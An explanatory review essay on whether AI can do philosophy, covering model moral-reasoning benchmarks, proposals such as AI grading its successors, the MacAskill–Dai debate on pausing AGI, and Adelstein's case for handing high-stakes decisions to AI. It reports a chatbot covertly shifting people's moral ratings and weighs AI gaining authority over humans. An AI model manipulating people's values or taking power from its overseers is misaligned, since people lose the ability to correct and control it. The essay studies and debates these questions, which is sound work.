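The models' lists also contained many points that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 cases where only the model made a point, compared with 2,542 where only the philosopher did. GPT-5.4 helped judge which points were unique, and its lists had the best ratio, so some of the advantage may reflect a preference for its own wording. Faults in the philosophers' lists explain part of the models' poor essay scores. About 44% broke the benchmark's rule on how general the points should be, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 percentage points.

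These results show that models can identify which considerations matter in a dilemma, but are less informative about whether models can weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points with its list, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but only 53.5% in its essay. A test on which a small model matches the best ones probably measures knowledge that all of them absorbed from text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI moral reasoning, recommends scoring that separates a passing mention of a moral principle from its use in an argument.

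Lazar's group also tested whether models' values fit together. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each more desirable than the last, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others. A coherent model should choose the more desirable statements in a set more often. The best models scored 70–80% for coherence, while a model without training as an assistant scored 10%. Coherence was higher on topics close to those in the models' alignment training. If that pattern holds, models are least dependable on unfamiliar questions, where people would most want philosophical help.

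The best evidence on how well AI judges arguments is Cooper and colleagues' dataset, although it covers only models from 2025 and earlier. It contains 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as ethics, decision theory and philosophy of mind, each rated by at least one expert. Models had to rank critiques of the same argument, and a wrong ranking counted as a larger error when the experts had rated the two critiques further apart. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.080, just under half the 0.173 for random guessing. One person rated almost all the critiques. Critiques written by models were also more often weak, so a model could have gained some of its score by recognising their style.

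No test has yet shown AI settling a philosophical question, and Strohmaier (2026) wrote in October, in *AI for Philosophy*, that there were no well-documented cases. But he expects AI to drive much of the research, because it can translate published theories into formal language and search for counterexamples on a scale that human philosophers cannot match. He thinks this will work best in subjects such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where formal methods can check some of the work.

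Personal impressions are weaker evidence. Adelstein ranks current models below PhD students and above most undergraduates. The *AI Philosophy Competition* should provide more systematic expert judgements. Its judges, who include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, will announce results at the end of January 2027. The essays must be mainly AI-generated, but entrants can guide the AI and choose what to submit, so the winning essays will show what a skilled user can get from a model rather than what it usually produces.

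### Letting AIs grade their successors

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so Adelstein proposes what he calls an escalating ladder. Human philosophers first grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers train the AIs to earn higher grades until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Developers could run several ladders separately and trust the conclusions they converge on.

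The first set of grades may already be unreliable, because human philosophers could reward polish, as Dai fears, and their standards may change. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports on a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they became stricter about what counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Their earlier standard may have been too low, or they may have been unwilling to give AI credit.

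Small errors could then build up. If each generation has a 90% chance of picking the better philosopher, the chance that ten generations all choose correctly is only about 35%. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but not if the mistake has changed its idea of good philosophy. On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse told Adelstein he doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough for the plan to succeed. They also discussed whether people could recognise superhuman philosophy, and how rejecting conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in mediocre ones.

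Good reasoning might also not lead to a single answer. Adelstein considers the possibility that an ideal follower of Kant, who puts duties first, would reason as well as an ideal utilitarian, who puts the best overall consequences first. Comparing separate ladders would reveal that kind of disagreement. Models from different companies already give noticeably different answers on Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethically difficult everyday scenarios described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most duty-minded, complying with only 24% of requests that would break a duty-based principle. Agreement between models would be harder to interpret, because models that learned from much the same text could converge on the same human error.

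### Testing ways of reasoning on questions with answers

Adelstein thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman may be the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories. The developers would test the AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. They could combine the answers of several of these AIs to limit the influence of any one AI's peculiarities.

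The plan avoids asking humans to grade philosophy, but it assumes that what works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones. The tests may not distinguish between constitutions that lead AIs to different moral views. Two AIs could predict elections and chemical reactions equally well and still disagree about whether it is right to kill one person to save five, because the tests didn't depend on their moral intuitions. Adelstein concedes that an AI may need the right starting intuitions. He hopes that superintelligences would lack common human biases, such as failing to care more about a problem when it affects more people, but deciding which moral intuitions are biases is itself a philosophical question.

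Cooper and colleagues' results give mixed evidence on whether skill carries over to philosophy. Models that were better in general were usually better at judging philosophical critiques, as we would expect from Shulman's plan. But giving a model extra time to reason before it answered made little difference and sometimes made its judgments worse. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not transfer well to questions without checkable answers.

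Shulman's plan also cannot begin until several superintelligences exist, which is too late for the decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to come first.

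## Would more time be worth more than better AI tools?

If trustworthy AI philosophers may arrive too late, another option is to slow everything else down. Dai and MacAskill argued about this in the comments under MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. There, MacAskill urges the effective altruism movement to work on problems that would remain even if AI never seized power, such as the rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion and coups carried out with AI. He would like about 15% of the movement's members to work mainly on causes outside its traditional ones, and later 30% or more.

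MacAskill and Dai both want to slow the intelligence explosion, and MacAskill particularly favours a pause once AI reaches human level. Both also want AI that is good at philosophy, though Dai wants it only if people can tell that it is.

MacAskill thinks the option to slow down AI development later would be extremely valuable, but he doesn't support slowing it down now. On the forum LessWrong, he called himself "pretty agnostic" about whether to speed it up or slow it down at present, and leaned towards thinking a speed-up mildly good. He argued that if AI reached human level sooner, a shortage of computing power would do more to limit the explosion that followed, and society would recognise the problem earlier.

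### Why Dai wants decades

Dai thinks that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, at least one of MacAskill's problems will probably remain at an unacceptable level. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness. Defending people against AI persuasion may require progress in metaphilosophy, which could take decades, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. The economics of AGI may also favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. In that case, a pause would help mainly by giving people time to discover that they should not build AGI.

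He also worries that if people join a movement to solve these problems, their identities, incomes and status would come to depend on having good solutions, or believing they do. They would then be reluctant to admit that the problems need more time than is available, which would make a pause harder to agree on.

Dai attributes his self-doubt to his early work in cryptography, where someone would soon find a clear flaw in an idea he had thought secure. Philosophers are rarely corrected so quickly and decisively. He also suspects that effective altruism attracts people who are too certain about one kind of altruism, though he exempts MacAskill. Another commenter, who studies how humans might gradually lose influence to AI, would not want to double the number of people in these fields if the newcomers leaned towards judging actions only by their consequences. They might focus too much on individuals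 and miss changes in cultures and institutions.

The opposite effect is also possible, since someone who spends two years on digital minds may learn how hard the subject is and become an advocate for pausing. MacAskill also points out in his post that hardly anyone else is working on these problems, and he calls effective altruism "the closest we've got" to the right movement for them. Dai's complaint is partly about what recruits hear at the start, so warning them early that the problems may be unsolvable in the time available would partly address it.

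### Six months or ten years

MacAskill replied that Dai should ask how much good people can expect to do, rather than whether they can solve a problem completely. He thinks the value of stretching out the intelligence explosion rises at most with the logarithm of its length. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same value, so going from six months to one year is worth as much as going from 10 years to 20, and is far easier to achieve.

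He suspects that the real curve flattens even faster, because more time adds nothing once people have solved a problem, and a short delay is enough to stop people being taken by surprise. The first reason shows only that the curve must flatten eventually. It could still get steeper for years before that.

Dai answered that his warning did not depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why a longer pause might bring increasing returns. One is that people may have to solve several problems to get a near-best future. He offered a simple example, in which the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years is:

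f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If there are four such problems, and solving one doesn't change the chance of solving the others, the chance of solving all four is f(x)^4, where f(x) is the chance of solving one.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.063 |
| 10 years | 0.750 | 0.316 |
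| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.586 |
| 30 years | 0.938 | 0.772 |

For a single problem, each decade adds half as much to the chance of solving it as the one before. For the chance of solving all four, the first decade adds about 25 percentage points, the second 27 and the third 19. The second decade adds slightly more than the first because progress on one problem barely raises the chance of solving all four while the others are likely to remain unsolved.

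MacAskill's comparison fails on these numbers. Going from six months to one year raises the chance of solving all four problems by about one percentage point, compared with 27 points for going from 10 years to 20. The extra six months would be the better goal only if they were nearly 30 times as likely to be achievable, which MacAskill may well believe.

Most of this gap comes from the ten-year scale, which Dai chose for illustration. Even for a single problem, where returns diminish from the start, the extra decade adds 12.5 points and the extra six months adds less than two. But if AI does most of the research and the chance of failure halves every six months, going from six months to one year adds 27 points, and going from 10 years to 20 adds almost nothing. So the disagreement is mainly about how long these problems take to solve with AI help, and neither man has good evidence on that.

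The slight advantage of the second decade also depends on the problems being independent. If one breakthrough solved all four, the chance of solving them all would equal the chance of solving one, and returns would diminish from the start. Dai's emphasis on metaphilosophy suggests that the problems are somewhat connected, since better methods in philosophy would help with many questions. He also counts three solutions out of four as a failure, but partial success has some value in the five-factor model from *Better Futures*.

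Dai's other two reasons apply mainly to long pauses. Technology to enhance human intelligence might become available, and each new cohort of enhanced people could greatly speed up the work as they grew up. Humanity might also reach a threshold of rationality and coordination at which it could make a near-optimal decision about AI, such as continuing the pause until the risk was acceptable. The last bit of time before that threshold would be extremely valuable. But nobody knows where the threshold is, and if it is close, a short pause might be enough.

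MacAskill also listed things people can do without a slowdown. Some match Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's proposals, such as training AI to work on the problems and getting decision-makers to listen to the results. Others include seeking agreement that AI systems must obey the law, and checking models for backdoors, hidden features that would let someone secretly control them. Dai objected that AI might learn to exploit human judgement instead of making progress, and asked what would happen if leaders could not or should not trust its answers. Those objections matter less for requiring AI to obey the law and checking for backdoors, because neither requires AI to settle a philosophical question.

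MacAskill and Dai each fear that the other's message will hinder progress. In his comments on LessWrong, MacAskill recalled talking to someone who took AI takeover seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen. One conversation is weak evidence, but so far there is no stronger evidence for Dai's fear that a movement will make its members overconfident.

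### Dai's plan if there is no pause

A commenter who was considering funding work on AI and philosophy asked what Dai would do with $1 billion to spend on AI labour if no pause came. Dai replied that strategic competence might matter even more than philosophical competence, because he had come to think that humans are terrible at strategy. He meant strategy at the highest level, such as deciding what to aim for. AI companies will probably work on the strategy needed to complete particular tasks, but they may neglect this higher-level kind.

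A donor with a strategically competent AI could begin by asking it what questions to ask, or what else to do with the money. The AI might also suggest how to persuade leaders and the public to consider its advice, since many of them would not think to ask for it or would not trust it.

Dai's own objection also applies to his fallback. He adds that people would still have to verify the AI's answers and prevent misuse, and a grand strategy may take decades to succeed or fail. Parts of a strategy are easier to check than moral philosophy because they depend on forecasts that turn out right or wrong, but a good forecaster could still recommend the wrong goal. Dai also wondered what Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would tell Musk about philosophy. If different AIs advise different leaders, each leader may simply become more confident.

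The same commenter asked MacAskill which of three positions he held. The first was that AI advice has a real chance of ending in moral catastrophe, but there is no prospect of a decades-long pause, so we should try to improve AI's philosophical ability instead. The second was that aligned AIs would not corrupt human values by accident, so giving everyone a share of the universe and letting them trade would produce a near-best future. The third was that we should leave the philosophical questions to AIs altogether, because they would make fewer mistakes than the people in charge.

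Dai had replied to this comment by February 2026, but MacAskill had not. MacAskill's other writing doesn't fit well with the optimistic view of trade, because he expects people to get the future badly wrong even if alignment succeeds. He is closer to the view that better AI philosophy is the practical option, although he has not said that a wiser world would pause for decades.

### How long does moral reflection take?

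In 2018, MacAskill suggested that the long reflection might involve 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, far longer than Dai's few decades. In another interview that year, he mentioned a million years.

MacAskill's view had changed by January 2026, when he published *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* for Forethought. In a footnote, he writes that superintelligence could provide so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". He therefore treats the long reflection, which he had promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord, as only one possible form of viatopia.

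The essay defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. By the illustrative figures in *Better Futures*, today's society would score about 8% (0.8 × 0.1) on this scale, so viatopia's expected value would have to be at least six times as high.

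MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to climbing to higher ground, which adventurers lost in the wilderness should do even if they don't yet know where to go. He would start with things useful whatever people later decide to pursue, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. He would also want better arguments to win out over time. None of these conditions requires viatopia to last for any particular period.

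Adelstein goes further in *For A Deep Reflection*. He thinks nobody could halt progress for 1,000 years while people reflected, but that AI-assisted reflection might eventually achieve more in a few years than humans could in a millennium. That would require much more than the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for technology, which would only cut 10,000 years of reflection to 1,000. But the original 10,000-year figure was meant to convey how much was at stake, so it is a poor baseline for calculations.

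In *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges (2026) argues that these estimates combine two processes that AI affects differently. One is learning, which means acquiring more accurate factual beliefs. AI can speed this up enormously, and people could accept its conclusions at once, although understanding them would take longer. The other is what he calls "becoming", a change in what people value and how they make decisions.

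Suppose an AI simulates a man's future and tells him that, with enough reflection, he would give up his wish for revenge. He would still want revenge, because being told this does not give him the experiences that would have changed his mind. The AI could also simulate different kinds of reflection and get different results, and Torges sees no special reason to treat any one method as the right one. Even if there are objective moral truths, people who learn them may not care enough to act on them. Torges concludes that AI can help as a mentor, coach or friend, but that the change itself happens on the timescale of a human life.

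This is a good objection to treating reflection as a calculation that a faster computer can finish sooner, but a less convincing estimate of how long people need. A single conversation can change someone's values, and a good coach might help a person do in months what would otherwise take years. The small experiment in which a chatbot shifted people's moral ratings without their noticing suggests both that AI can change values quickly and why that is dangerous. Torges accepts that people will have to learn which influences serve them and which undermine them, and that learning also takes time.

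Slow reflection may not require a long pause in AI development. People could keep changing their values after superintelligence arrived, as long as nobody had made irreversible decisions in the meantime. But Dai's concern would remain, because people would be reflecting with the help of AIs whose philosophical judgement they could not check.

### Should AI make the decisions?

Adelstein would eventually have AIs do more than advise. His *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues for handoff, which means giving AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks AIs could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with an intelligence explosion. He wants them to change their values in response to good arguments, because AIs that kept the moral beliefs of the 21st century would also keep its mistakes.

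His case depends on how much value a moral mistake could lose. He guesses that if there are moral truths, reflective superintelligent AIs would probably find them and create an optimal world. If there are none, the AIs could work out a compromise between the moral views people would hold after ideal reflection. He estimates that this compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that a world following no particular set of values would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. The world he expects without handoff would therefore have less than 1% of the value of the optimal world.

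Population ethics shows how he reaches such low figures. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, so its ideal world could contain an enormous number of lives that are only slightly good. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, so they could rank that world below one with no people at all. The percentages are guesses, and the argument also depends on AIs being much better than people at choosing between such theories.

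Adelstein doubts that advice alone would be enough, because people might not believe an unwelcome moral conclusion, or might believe it and not care. But people who won't follow an AI's moral advice have little reason to give it the power to overrule them. He suggests that rival groups might each agree to hand over power because they expect the AI to take their side, or that authority might pass to AI gradually as people come to rely on its decisions.

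He would not hand over most decisions to AIs yet. He would first want strong evidence that they are not scheming, and he would want philosophers to judge them better at philosophy than the best humans. The AIs should also be vastly more intelligent than people, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and not want to lock in their current values. They should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. After that, humans should spend a period making the most important decisions in consultation with AI. Meeting all these conditions could take a long time, so someone could accept Adelstein's argument and still support Dai's pause.

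One route he finds promising is to give digital minds political rights. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions, and he argues that this would extend liberal principles rather than abandon them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more wary of such rights and worry that AI systems could gain votes by copying themselves.

Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has become too close to AI companies and "too open to handing the future to AI", and calls on humanists to take the lead. That closeness would not show that Adelstein is wrong about who would make better decisions. But somebody has to judge whether an AI meets his conditions, and the companies that build it will have the best evidence and a great deal to gain from saying that it does.

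Torges objects that handoff would still leave people to choose between an AI that serves their present values, one that serves the values they would have after reflection, and one that follows moral truths they may dislike. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein said he leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good, which he expects to converge with what people would want on reflection. If the two don't converge, choosing between those AIs is a major moral decision that humans would have to make before they could draw on the AI's judgement.

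Adelstein proposes a deal to protect people who would dislike the result. Human values would govern the nearby part of space, and AIs would use distant regions to create as much value as possible. Humans would keep control of the decisions that affect them most. But the AIs would be far more powerful than the humans and free to revise their values, so the deal's safety would depend on whether the AIs still thought they should keep it.
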